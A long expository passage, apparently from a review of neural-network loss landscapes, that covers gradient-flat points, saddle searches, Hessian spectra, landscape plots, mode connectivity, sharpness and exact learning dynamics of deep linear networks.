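Every stationary point satisfies H∇L = 0, because its gradient ∇L is zero. Points that satisfy this equation with a nonzero gradient cause trouble for the search methods. At these points the loss slopes in the direction of the gradient but has no curvature in that direction, so the Hessian H cannot be used to estimate where the slope might reach zero. Minimization of the squared gradient norm stops there because the gradient of that objective is proportional to H∇L. Newton's equation has no solution, and the usual substitute, which uses only the Hessian's eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, gives a step of length zero.

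The two-weight network has two such points, at a = b = 0.58 and a = b = −0.58. They aren't traps, because the gradient gets smaller in both directions along the line a = b. Frye and colleagues give an example with a real trap:

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40

The slope in y is zero only at y = 0. The slope in x is x³ − 6x + 9, which factors into (x + 3)(x² − 3x + 3), and the second factor is never zero. So the only stationary point is (−3, 0), the global minimum. The curvature in x is 3x² − 6, which is zero at x = ±√2, or about ±1.41. At these two places on the line y = 0 the gradient lies in the kernel:

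| Point (x, y) | Slope in x | Curvature in x | Effect on a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | 0 | 21 | true target |
| (−1.41, 0) | 14.66 | 0 | barrier |
| (1.41, 0) | 3.34 | 0 | false target |

A method that shrinks the gradient, started at x = 2, moves towards 1.41 and stays there, because the slope would have to rise from 3.34 to 14.66 before the method could reach −3. Ordinary gradient descent can reach −3 from the same start, since the function falls all the way from x = 2 to −3.

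Newton's method is more erratic. From x = 2 it steps to 1.17 and then to 3.04, where the slope is much larger. If it is restricted to steps that shrink the gradient, it bounces around the false target at 1.41 in ever shorter steps. But the curvature near that point is almost zero, so some steps are huge, and from x = 1.5 it happens to jump straight to −3.

### One hundred searches

To see how often this happens in a neural network, Frye and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on 10,000 MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. It had hidden layers of 8 and 16 units and a smooth nonlinearity. They ran Newton-MR 100 times, for 500 steps each, from weights saved during training. At every step they measured how much of the gradient no Newton step could cancel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and called points with values above 0.9 gradient-flat.

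| Where the run ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Likely stationary point (squared gradient below 10⁻¹⁰) | 14% |
| Gradient-flat region, above the cutoff | 28% |
| Neither | 58% |

Of the 100 runs, 99 passed through a point where at least half of the gradient was in the kernel, and 89 passed through a point that counted as gradient-flat. Even a partial overlap with the kernel can greatly slow Newton's method, which may account for many of the runs that ended at neither kind of point.

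A small gradient did not reliably indicate a stationary point. One run ended at an almost perfectly gradient-flat point with a squared gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which was smaller than at any moment during training but still 200,000 times the cutoff. Without a check for flatness, this point could easily have been mistaken for a stationary point.

Frye and colleagues plotted index against loss for the flattest point of each run and got the familiar rising curve, with no minima at high loss. But most of the points they plotted were not stationary. The curve probably still appeared because it also describes ordinary points of the surface. With squared error, the negative curvature comes from the network's errors and shrinks as they do, whether or not the gradient is zero.

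The few points that passed the strict cutoff were off the curve. Their loss equaled that of a network with all its weights set to zero, and their index was low but nonzero. The earlier results had seemed to exclude this combination of high loss and low index.

Frye and colleagues suspect that many of the points in the two earlier studies were also gradient-flat. Pennington and Bahri's cutoff of 10⁻⁶ falls in the middle of the values for the false points in the new experiment. Dauphin and colleagues reported no cutoff, and in one of their training experiments, a method related to their search seems to have stopped with a gradient of length about 1, only a tenth of its length during training. This evidence is indirect because the 2014 paper leaves out details needed to repeat the work exactly.

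The search method gave similar results in two further experiments. On an MNIST digit classifier, about 90% of 60 runs encountered a gradient-flat point, though fewer ended at one. On a network with 1,160 weights, trained to memorize random labels for 50 images, 31 of 50 runs encountered one. That network also had a bad local minimum with a loss of ln 2, the loss from giving both classes a probability of one half. Ordinary training of the same network fitted at least 48 of the 50 labels.

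The penalty on large weights in this network's loss may have created the minimum. In the three-weight network, every second derivative is zero at the origin, so adding even a tiny multiple of a² + b² + c² to the loss turns that saddle into a local minimum. The memorizing network also had three layers of weights and no biases, and with all its weights at zero its loss would be exactly ln 2.

These results remove most of the numerical evidence that bad minima are absent, but they don't show that bad minima are common or that training ends up in them. The results come from very small networks. Frye and colleagues expect gradient-flat regions to be more common in larger networks, whose Hessians have more eigenvalues near zero.

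### Saddle searches from chemistry

Chemists have long mapped energy surfaces by finding the minima first and then the lowest passes between them, which are saddles where the Hessian has a single negative eigenvalue. *Perspective: Energy Landscapes for Machine Learning* (2017) applies these methods to neural networks. To find minima, basin-hopping randomly changes the weights, descends to the nearest minimum, and keeps or rejects the result according to its loss. Eigenvector-following then climbs along one eigenvector of the Hessian while descending in all other directions, until it reaches a pass. A tree diagram called a disconnectivity graph shows the results, with branches that end at the minima and join at the height of the passes between them.

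Zero eigenvalues are a problem here too. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) maps the loss landscapes of networks that learn whether exactly one of two inputs is on, which is about the smallest task that needs a hidden layer. It maps only losses that include a penalty on every weight, so that the passes are well defined. Such a penalty can create minima that the original loss doesn't have, as the memorizing network suggests.

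High-index saddle dynamics extends the climbing idea to saddles with any chosen number k of negative eigenvalues. At each step it finds the k eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues, then moves uphill along them and downhill along the rest. Reversing part of a nonzero gradient can't make it zero, so the method can't stop at a gradient-flat point, as Newton's method can. But it can be slow. Luo, Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Accelerated high-index saddle dynamics method for searching high-index saddle points*, tried it on a five-layer linear network with 440 weights, starting near a known saddle with 16 negative eigenvalues. The basic method took 4,830 steps. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, reduced this to 382.

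The theory now covers some saddles with zero eigenvalues. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Convergence of high-index saddle dynamics for degenerate saddle points on critical manifolds* that the method converges to a continuous family of saddles if it starts close enough and the loss has nonzero curvature in every direction leading off the family. If the saddles have s negative and m zero eigenvalues, any k from s to s + m works. In the three-weight network, the saddles along the axes meet the curvature condition, but the origin does not.

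Yin, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Hybrid Newton–BFGS High-index Saddle Dynamics for Accelerating Saddle-point Searches*, sped up the method further by using curvature estimates to set its steps. One of their tests was on a continuous family of saddles in a neural network's loss landscape. But a network with 440 weights is still tiny, and starting near a known saddle tests a method's speed, not its ability to draw a fair sample, which was hard even for the linear autoencoder. *Improved high-index saddle dynamics for finding saddle points and solution landscape* (2025) describes a variant that could in theory find every stationary point if there are finitely many. Overparameterized networks usually have infinitely many, because the zero-loss solutions alone form a continuous set.

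## Measurements of the loss around trained networks

Searches for stationary points have only worked on very small networks. It is much easier to train a network and measure the loss around its final weights. Researchers have done this for language models with up to 100 billion weights. The measurements don't require the gradient to be exactly zero, and they concern the solutions that people use.

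### Curvature without the full Hessian

For a network with 28 million weights, the Hessian has almost 800 trillion entries, far too many to store. Multiplying it by a single vector v is cheap, though, because the product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. A program can compute this product by differentiating twice, or estimate it from two gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε

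In the two-weight network at (1, 1), with v = (1, 0) and ε = 0.01, the two gradients are (0.01, 0.0101) and (−0.01, −0.0099), so Hv is (1, 1). Multiplying by H again gives (2, 2), and each further multiplication doubles the vector, so the sharpness at (1, 1) is 2.

The Lanczos method extracts more information from the same products. It starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian, each time subtracting the parts that lie along the previous vectors. The lengths and overlaps it records form a small matrix with one row per multiplication. The eigenvalues of this matrix approximate those of the Hessian, most accurately at the two ends of the range. The method also estimates what share of the Hessian's eigenvalues lies in each part of the range. *WinQ* (2026) applies it to language models, computing the loss from 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text.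 *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) reports that one random starting vector was enough and that accuracy depended mainly on the number of multiplications.

Rounding errors limit that number because they stop the vectors from staying perpendicular, which produces false copies of eigenvalues. For this reason *HessFormer* (2025), which measured a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, could not go beyond ten multiplications. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, reached 100 billion weights by spreading the work over many processors. Each product took about as much computation as two ordinary gradients. They put the typical error of a product at around 10⁻⁵ with 32-bit numbers and around 10⁻² with the 16-bit format common in training. With the 16-bit format, ε has to be about 0.1, so the estimate averages the curvature over a stretch of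 the landscape and can miss finer variations.

### A few steep directions

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed every eigenvalue of the loss Hessian for a network with about 5,000 weights. After training, nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero, and a handful were much larger. They then trained small networks on random points drawn from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, with one class per cluster. The number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes every time. Making the network bigger added eigenvalues near zero but no large ones.

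Their explanation uses the split of the Hessian into two terms described earlier. The term that depends on the network's errors should be small near the end of training. For a network with a single output, the other term is a sum with one piece per training example, and each piece has curvature only along the gradient of the output on that example. With M weights and N examples, at least M − N eigenvalues of this term are therefore zero. If the examples in a class have similar gradients, their pieces nearly coincide, and only about one steep direction per class remains.

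In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), Vardan Papyan found the same pattern in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights trained on 50,000 images. The large eigenvalues came from the term without the errors, as the explanation requires. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019) traces them to averages of the derivatives of the network's class scores. In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), Papyan identified a second group of eigenvalues between the large ones and those near zero. A network with K classes has K large eigenvalues and K(K − 1) intermediate ones, so 10 and 90 for ten classes. *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2024) describes the reason for this exact structure as an open question and looks for it in neural collapse, in which the features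 of each class shrink to a point.

The steep directions reflect the classes in the data, and the many flat ones reflect the surplus of weights. Training may not end at a true minimum. Sagun and colleagues still found some negative Hessian eigenvalues long after the loss had stopped improving, though these were much smaller in size than the large positive ones.

### Slices through the landscape

A plot of the landscape shows the loss at w + αδ + βη as α and β vary, where w is the trained network and δ and η are two directions, usually random. It is difficult to decide how long the directions should be. In the two-weight network, adding 0.1 to both weights raises the loss from zero to 0.02 at (1, 1) and to 0.52 at (10, 0.1), although the network computes the same function at these two points.

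*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) introduced filter normalization to deal with this. A filter here is the group of weights that feeds one unit. The method rescales each random direction so that its part for every filter is as long as the filter. In the two-weight network, each weight then changes in proportion to its size. Adding 10% to both weights raises the loss to 0.02 at either point.

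The best-known plots by Li and colleagues compare image classifiers with and without skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. The loss around a 56-layer network looks smooth and bowl-shaped with skip connections, but steep and jagged without them. This is consistent with their training results, as they could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections.

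A point that looks like the bottom of a bowl in a slice of the loss landscape may be a saddle in the full space. The curvature along any direction is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and a random direction gives them all similar weight, so a surplus of positive eigenvalues hides the negative ones. In *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) built a saddle with 1,000 positive eigenvalues and somewhat fewer negative ones, all of the same size. It looked like a saddle in only about 0.5% of 10,000 random slices.

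They then sliced real networks along the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues:

| Network | Weights | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 855,770 | 5,007.9 | −16.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6,956,298 | 1,937.5 | −109.1 |

Random slices showed a minimum in both cases, but the eigenvector slices showed a saddle. For DenseNet-121, moving along the downward direction cut the training loss to less than a tenth of its original value. The network at that lower point was worse, however, because its loss on test images was large.

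Li and colleagues had anticipated the problem and mapped the ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue across their slices. In the smooth regions the negative curvature was slight, less than 1% of the positive curvature for a DenseNet-type network. Böttcher and Wheeler's figures give a ratio of 0.3% for ResNet-56 and nearly 6% for DenseNet-121. The smooth plots show the average shape roughly correctly, but they can't establish that a network has reached a minimum.

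### The straight line from start to finish

In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) computed the loss at evenly spaced points on the line from the random starting weights to the trained ones, for seven kinds of network. In most cases the loss fell smoothly along the whole line. A convolutional network had one low barrier near the start, and a generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, which training had gone around. They concluded that "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize".

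They acknowledged that the line is not the path training took. They had also picked only networks known to perform well. A smooth loss along the line shows that an easy route existed, but not that training took it or would have failed without it.

Later work undermined the link to easy training. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, trained simple image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent. With small steps, the loss always fell steadily along the straight line from the initial to the final weights, but with a step size of 1, it failed to do so in 71% of runs. On a harder set of image tasks, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, broke the pattern about three times as often as stochastic gradient descent. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity to a standard size, also broke it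 often. These networks still trained without much difficulty.

In all the exceptions, the weights had moved a long way. Lucas and colleagues proved a related condition for squared error. Moving along the line also moves the network's output towards its target, and if the output's path turns through less than 90 degrees in total, the loss must fall throughout. They also measured the loss along lines to the same solution from random starting points unrelated to the run, and it behaved in the same way. The shape of the loss along the line therefore provides little evidence about the particular path that training took.

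It says little about the quality of the solution either. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, changed one aspect of training at a time, mostly for an 18-layer image classifier, and recorded both the line and the test accuracy. Four of their changes cover every combination:

| Change | Barriers on the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
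| Start from a network trained on a larger image collection | None | Better |
| Remove batch normalization | None | Worse |
| Add layers | Higher for single layers | Better |
| Start from a network trained on random labels, without weight decay | Higher for single layers | Worse |

In another test, Vlaar and Frankle took networks with a loss barrier on the straight line between their initial and trained weights, and restarted training from the top of the barrier. The loss there was higher than at a random start, but the networks trained faster than they had the first time and ended up more accurate.

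### Paths between separate solutions

Two runs with different random starts end at different weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the loss can rise steeply along the line between them, which suggests that they lie in separate valleys. In the two-weight network the valleys are separate, because any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through a point where one of the weights is zero, which makes the loss 1/2.

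An extra hidden unit removes the obstacle. Suppose the output is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x and training has reached a₁ = b₁ = 1, with the second unit's weights at zero. Now let a₁ = b₁ = √(1 − t) and a₂ = b₂ = √t, and increase t from 0 to 1. The sum of the products stays at 1, so the loss stays at zero. The first unit's weights are now zero, and they can move to a₁ = b₁ = −1 while the second unit's weights return to zero. The loss can stay at zero during this step too, so the two solutions lie in one connected, curved valley.

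In 2018 two groups found such bent valleys in practical image classifiers, a phenomenon now called mode connectivity. Garipov and colleagues kept two trained networks fixed, placed a third point between them, and trained that point to lower the average loss along the two straight segments joining it to the networks. This single bend was enough to connect the networks at low loss. Draxler and colleagues used a method from chemistry for finding the lowest-energy path between two states of a molecule. They placed a chain of points between the networks and moved the chain into regions of low loss. The loss along the resulting paths stayed close to its value at the ends.

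Much of the barrier on the straight line arises because the two networks order their hidden units differently. Swapping two hidden units, together with all their weights, doesn't change what a network computes. In the network with two hidden units, one run might end with the first unit's weights at 1 and the second's at 0, and another run with the reverse. Halfway between them all four weights are 0.5, the output is 0.5x and the loss is 0.125. If we first swap the units in one of the networks, the two solutions coincide and there is no barrier.

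Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the straight line between most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent has no barrier once the units are suitably reordered. A year later, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa removed the barrier between two independently trained ResNets by reordering their units, but the networks had to be far wider than usual.

These results make it hard to defend the view that minima are isolated in large networks. Sagun and colleagues had already questioned that view when they found no barrier on the line between a small-batch and a large-batch solution that others would have assigned to different basins. Huang and Deng cite a 2019 proof by Quynh Nguyen that in sufficiently wide networks with certain piecewise-linear units, all weight settings with a loss below any given level form one connected set. The proof covers leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope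 for negative inputs, but not ordinary ReLUs, and it requires a layer with more units than training examples. Lavie, Levi and Kahn still describe connected minima in networks of ordinary size as a conjecture in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026).

Nguyen's result doesn't rule out spurious minima like those that Ding, Li and Sun constructed for wide networks. Where the result applies, it implies that there is a path out of such a minimum along which the loss never increases. But the path crosses a flat region, where the gradient doesn't indicate which direction gradient descent should take.

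A connected valley can also contain networks that make quite different predictions on new data. In 2022 Juneja and colleagues compared many copies of the language model BERT, trained from the same pre-trained weights on the same task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The copies fell into groups, with no barrier in test loss along straight lines between copies in the same group, but barriers along lines between groups. On specially written test sentences, one group mostly relied on which words the two sentences shared, and another used syntax.

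Lubana and colleagues reported a similar result for image classifiers trained on pictures with an artificial cue that revealed the class. Curved low-loss paths could join networks that relied on the cue to networks that did not, but straight ones could not. A straight low-loss path is therefore some evidence that two networks use the same cues, while a curved one is much weaker evidence because it may join almost any two solutions.

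### Flat and sharp minima

If solutions with the same training loss differ in their predictions, a local measurement that identifies the good ones would be useful. The oldest candidate is flatness. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that if the loss stays low when the weights change a little, the weights don't need to be precise, so the network is in a sense simpler. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017, when they found that training with large batches gave slightly worse test results than training with small ones, at similar training accuracy. The large-batch solutions were also sharper, meaning that the loss rose higher within a small neighbourhood of them.

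Dinh and colleagues replied in the same year that sharpness in this sense is partly arbitrary. In the two-weight network, multiplying one weight and dividing the other by the same number changes the sharpness but not the predictions. Similarly, multiplying the weights into a layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 changes the sharpness but not the output. So sharpness can't by itself determine how well a network generalizes. The solutions that training finds may still differ in sharpness for a more meaningful reason.

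Li and colleagues showed that rescaling matters in practice too. They trained a nine-layer image classifier using batch sizes of 128 and 8,192. On the line between the two solutions, the small-batch one looked flatter without weight decay and sharper with it, even though it had the lower test error both times. The reversal came from the size of the weights. Small batches mean more updates in each pass through the data, so weight decay shrinks the weights more, and smaller weights are more sensitive to a change of fixed size. In plots with filter normalization, the large-batch solutions were sharper, though not dramatically.

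Filter normalization is one way to address the rescaling objection. Another is to vary each weight in proportion to its size and record the highest loss. In the two-weight network with ab = 1, this gives the same value everywhere on the valley floor, as it should, since those points all compute the same function.

Large comparisons have given mixed support to sharpness as a predictor of generalization. Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and tested more than 40 possible predictors of generalization. Some measures of sharpness were among the best, while many measures based on the size of the weights did badly. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested sharpness measures that don't change when the weights are rescaled, using more modern networks, including image models trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned versions of BERT. Sharpness didn't correlate well with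 generalization in these networks. It correlated mostly with training settings such as the step size, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data from a different source.

The link to training settings makes even the positive correlations hard to interpret. If a larger step size both flattens the solution and improves predictions in some other way, flatness and generalization will be correlated even though neither causes the other. If the step size helps in one task and hurts in another, the correlation will change sign. Measurements at the end points cannot show whether flatness itself improves generalization, because that depends on what would have happened if only the sharpness had been changed.

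### Recent measurements on language models

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained language models with 170 million weights for 20,480 steps each, using batches of 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. Larger batches led to narrower basins, as in Keskar and colleagues' work, but this time to a lower loss on held-out text. The comparison is uneven because the model with the largest batches had read about 160 billion tokens and the one with the smallest about 10 billion. For the same amount of text, small batches lowered the loss faster.

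Zhou and colleagues explain the trade-off with a formula for where noisy training tends to settle. It favours basins with a low value of

F = L + (τ/2) log det H

where L is the loss at the bottom, det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues there, and the noise level τ is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. With less noise, depth counts for more and width for less. In line with this, cutting the step size by a factor of 16 and enlarging the batch by the same factor gave nearly identical loss curves. But the formula assumes that every eigenvalue is positive, and the measured spectra of overparameterized networks have most of theirs near zero.

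Flatness can help predict a network's performance even if it doesn't explain it. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses a short trial run to predict how well a fine-tuned language model will perform. One of its signals is the average rise in loss after random changes to the weights. Dinh and colleagues' objection applies because the changes have a fixed size, but the prediction can still work as long as the correlation holds for the models in question.

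Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, measure curvature without using the Hessian. They take the direction of the next training update and look for the smallest step along it that would raise the loss. Dividing 2 by that step size gives what they call critical sharpness, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss to compute. It reflects the curvature only along the update, so it can be lower than the true sharpness. They used it to follow OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, through its training.

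Kalra and colleagues also measured how far an update on one kind of data can go before it raises the loss on another. They trained the pre-trained OLMo-2 further on mixtures of mathematics and the original web text. Scores on school mathematics problems usually rose most when the steps were large enough to leave the region where the loss on web text stayed low, but scores on a broad test of knowledge held up best inside that region. The best compromise was a mixture with about 60% web text, close to the 70% they had estimated from the curvature before training.

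## Training paths that can be solved exactly

Measuring the loss near a trained network's final weights doesn't show how training reached them. In principle, the equations of gradient flow determine that path for any network, but they usually can't be solved exactly. Deep linear networks are the best-known exception, because for suitable data and starting weights, a formula gives what the network has learned at every moment of training.

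### One component at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived a formula for the training path of a linear network with one hidden layer and squared error. They assumed whitened inputs, meaning that the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Training then depends only on the starting weights and the correlations between the inputs and the target outputs.

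A singular value decomposition splits the matrix of these correlations into components. Each component links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link. The components normally interfere with each other during training because they share hidden units. To prevent this, Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights that send each component through its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others. Gradient flow preserves this alignment, so each component develops independently. If a is the size of its weights into the hidden layer and b the size of its weights out of it, then

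da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab)

These are the equations of the two-weight network with a target of s instead of 1. The product u = ab is the amount of the component that the network has learned, and it grows at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u). Saxe and colleagues took a and b to be equal, a reasonable approximation for small random starting weights. Then a² + b² = 2u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The growth is slow at first, because u is small, and slow again near the end, because s − u is small. From a starting value u₀, the solution is

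u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

and u reaches half its final value at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s. Stronger components therefore come first. From u₀ = 0.001, a component with s = 3 gets halfway at t = 1.33 and one with s = 1 at t = 3.45. The table follows a network with just these two components, whose loss is half the sum of the squares of s − u:

| Time | Learned of the component with s = 3 | Learned of the component with s = 1 | Loss |
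|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

Smaller starting weights increase the time between the two stages. With u₀ = 0.000001, the halfway times are 2.49 and 6.91, and between them the loss stays close to 0.5 for a while before it falls again. Plateaus followed by sudden drops are also common when nonlinear networks are trained, and Saxe and colleagues wanted to explain this behaviour.

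Because the aligned start is artificial, Saxe and colleagues also simulated training from ordinary small random weights. The task had 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. The linear network followed the formula closely, even though its components interfered at first. A network with tanh units, which are nearly linear for small inputs, also came close. They warned that this agreement probably depends on the task, and that the formula should fail once the units leave their linear range.

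With L layers of weights instead of two, all starting at the same size, the equation becomes

du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

For large L, the growth rate is nearly proportional to u² when u is small, so a deep network with small weights starts learning very slowly. Better starting weights remove most of the delay. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to 100 layers on MNIST, tuning the step size for each depth. When the starting weights were aligned, the number of training steps needed levelled off as depth grew. Networks that started from random weights scaled in the usual way needed more and more steps as depth grew, but those that started from random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, did not.

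### Where the conservation law comes from

In the two-weight network a² − b² stays constant under gradient flow, and the same holds for every component here. Saxe and colleagues derived this from the rescaling symmetry of the loss. Since the loss doesn't change when a grows and b shrinks by the same small percentage, it has no slope in the direction (a, −b):

a ∂L/∂a − b ∂L/∂b = 0

Under gradient flow the two derivatives are −da/dt and −db/dt. Substituting them gives a da/dt − b db/dt = 0, and the left-hand side is half the rate of change of a² − b².

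A deep linear network has many more symmetries, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbouring layers leaves the product unchanged. If Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ are the weight matrices of those layers, every entry of

Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ

stays constant. In a ReLU network the rescaling symmetry holds for each hidden unit, which therefore conserves the difference between the squared sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights.

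Most smooth activation functions lack this symmetry. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived an exact formula for how the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers then drifts. The drift depends on

zσ′(z) − σ(z)

where z is the input to a unit, σ the activation function and σ′ its slope. This expression is zero for linear units and ReLUs. For tanh it is about −2z³/3 near zero, which at z = 0.1 is less than 1% of the unit's output. The conservation law is thus a good approximation early in training, as long as the weights are small.

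### A convergence proof that follows the path

Landscape proofs run into trouble with deep linear networks because some of the saddles are non-strict. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, got around this by studying only the region that a run passes through. They assumed whitened inputs and squared error, so that the loss is, up to a constant, half the squared distance between the product of all the weight matrices and a target matrix. The hidden layers must be at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower. Gradient descent with a small enough step size then converges to a global minimum if the starting weights meet two conditions:

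- **Approximate balance:** for every pair of neighbouring layers, Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ is nearly equal to WⱼWⱼᵀ.
- **Deficiency margin:** the distance from the starting product to the target is at most σ − m, where σ is the smallest singular value of the target and m is some positive number.

Since σ is also the distance from the target to the nearest matrix of lower rank, the margin means that the loss starts below the loss of any product without full rank. For N layers and step size η, the loss falls from its starting value ℓ to ε within

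log(ℓ/ε) / (η m^(2(N−1)/N))

steps.

In the three-weight network, the target is 1, so the margin requires the product abc to lie between m and 2 − m. All the saddles, including the non-strict one at the origin, have a product of zero and a loss of 1/2. If a run meets the margin condition, its loss starts below 1/2 and only decreases, so it can't reach any of the saddles.

This doesn't yet prove convergence, because the region where the loss is below 1/2 extends to infinity, and the loss becomes arbitrarily steep there. Balanced weights keep the run out of these steep parts. If the three weights have equal size, each is at least the cube root of m, and the squared length of the gradient is at least 6m^(4/3) times the loss, so the loss shrinks exponentially under gradient flow. For finite steps, Arora and colleagues also had to show that the weights stay nearly balanced throughout the run.

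Training can fail if either condition is missing. If the three-weight network starts at a = b = c = −0.1, its weights are perfectly balanced but their product is negative, and gradient descent converges to the origin. If the two-weight network starts at (100, 0.001), the product is 0.1, so it has a margin, but the weights are badly unbalanced. One step with η = 0.1 increases the product to about 900.

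The speed guarantee is very loose. For the two-weight network started at a = b = 0.71, where m is 0.5, the theorem requires a step size of at most 2.5 millionths and guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the loss within about 5.4 million steps. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 achieves the same reduction in 20 steps.

It is also unclear how often ordinary starts meet both conditions. For a network with a single output and very small random weights, the chance that the start has a margin is close to one half. Smaller weights improve the balance but reduce the margin, which slows the guaranteed convergence. Arora and colleagues designed a random start that meets both conditions with a fixed probability in the single-output case, but they left the usual method, independent Gaussian weights in each layer, as an open problem.

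With several outputs, a run that starts from small weights often has no margin. To have one, the run in the table above would need to start with a loss below 0.5, but it starts at 5. It still succeeds, going past saddles that runs covered by the theorem never encounter.

### From saddle to saddle

That run begins near the saddle at the origin and then passes near the saddle where the network has learned only the component with s = 3. With smaller starting weights, it would come closer to both saddles and stay near them longer. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and explaining it requires knowing both the landscape and the path.

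The loss landscape determines where training can stall. By Baldi and Hornik's theorem, the network with these two components has saddles at losses of 5, 4.5 and 0.5. At the 4.5 saddle, it has learned only the weaker component. The run in the table doesn't go near that saddle, but a run would if the stronger component started at a billionth and the weaker one at 0.1. The weaker component would then reach half its final value at t = 1.10 and the stronger one only at t = 3.64, with a loss of 4.49 around t = 2.5. Both runs have the same saddles, so the order in which a run passes near them must depend on its starting point and the growth rates along the way.

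*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) analyses gradient flow in the limit where the size of the random starting weights goes to zero. It proves that the flow leaves the origin along a path on which the network behaves as if each hidden layer had a single unit, so the product of the weight matrices has rank one. The flow then comes arbitrarily close to a saddle of rank one. This happens with probability one for two or three layers of weights, and with probability at least one half for more layers. The proof requires the correlations in the data to have a single strongest component.

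They conjectured that the process repeats, with each escape raising the rank by one until the network fits the data. Half of the argument for a further step is already there: the best solution of a narrow network becomes a saddle when idle units make the network wider, unless it is already a global minimum. The obstacles to the other half are instructive:

- **The direction of approach:** random starting weights almost never point in a direction from which the run can't escape the origin, at least in the cases covered with certainty. By the time a run reaches the next saddle, training has shaped its direction, and nobody has ruled out a bad one. Adding a little noise near the saddle would solve this.
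- **The shape of the saddle:** in a network with three or more layers of weights, the second derivatives all vanish at the origin. At the next saddle some directions curve upwards, and the run has to escape through the remaining flat ones, which makes the analysis harder.

So the missing information is partly about the path and partly about the landscape close to it, and a list of all the saddles and their indices would not include either.

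The order of learning can affect generalization. Jacot and colleagues trained deep linear networks to fill in a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. The error on the missing entries approached zero when the starting weights were small, but networks with large starting weights, which trained in the lazy regime where weights barely move, did no better than predicting zero everywhere. Small starting weights helped because they led gradient flow through low-rank matrices before higher-rank ones, and the correct matrix had low rank.

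### Units in other architectures

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extended the account well beyond linear networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They define a unit as a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that a network slides across an image) or an attention head (the part of a language model that moves information between tokens). They call a solution simple if a network with few units can express it.

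The account of the landscape begins with stationary points of narrow networks, which remain stationary in wider ones. One way to widen a network is to copy a unit and divide its outgoing weights between the two copies. The output stays the same, and the new gradients are equal or proportional to the old ones, so they are also zero. Adding a unit with zero weights also works if such a unit outputs zero. Under mild conditions, solutions of the narrow network that don't fit the data become saddles in the wider one.

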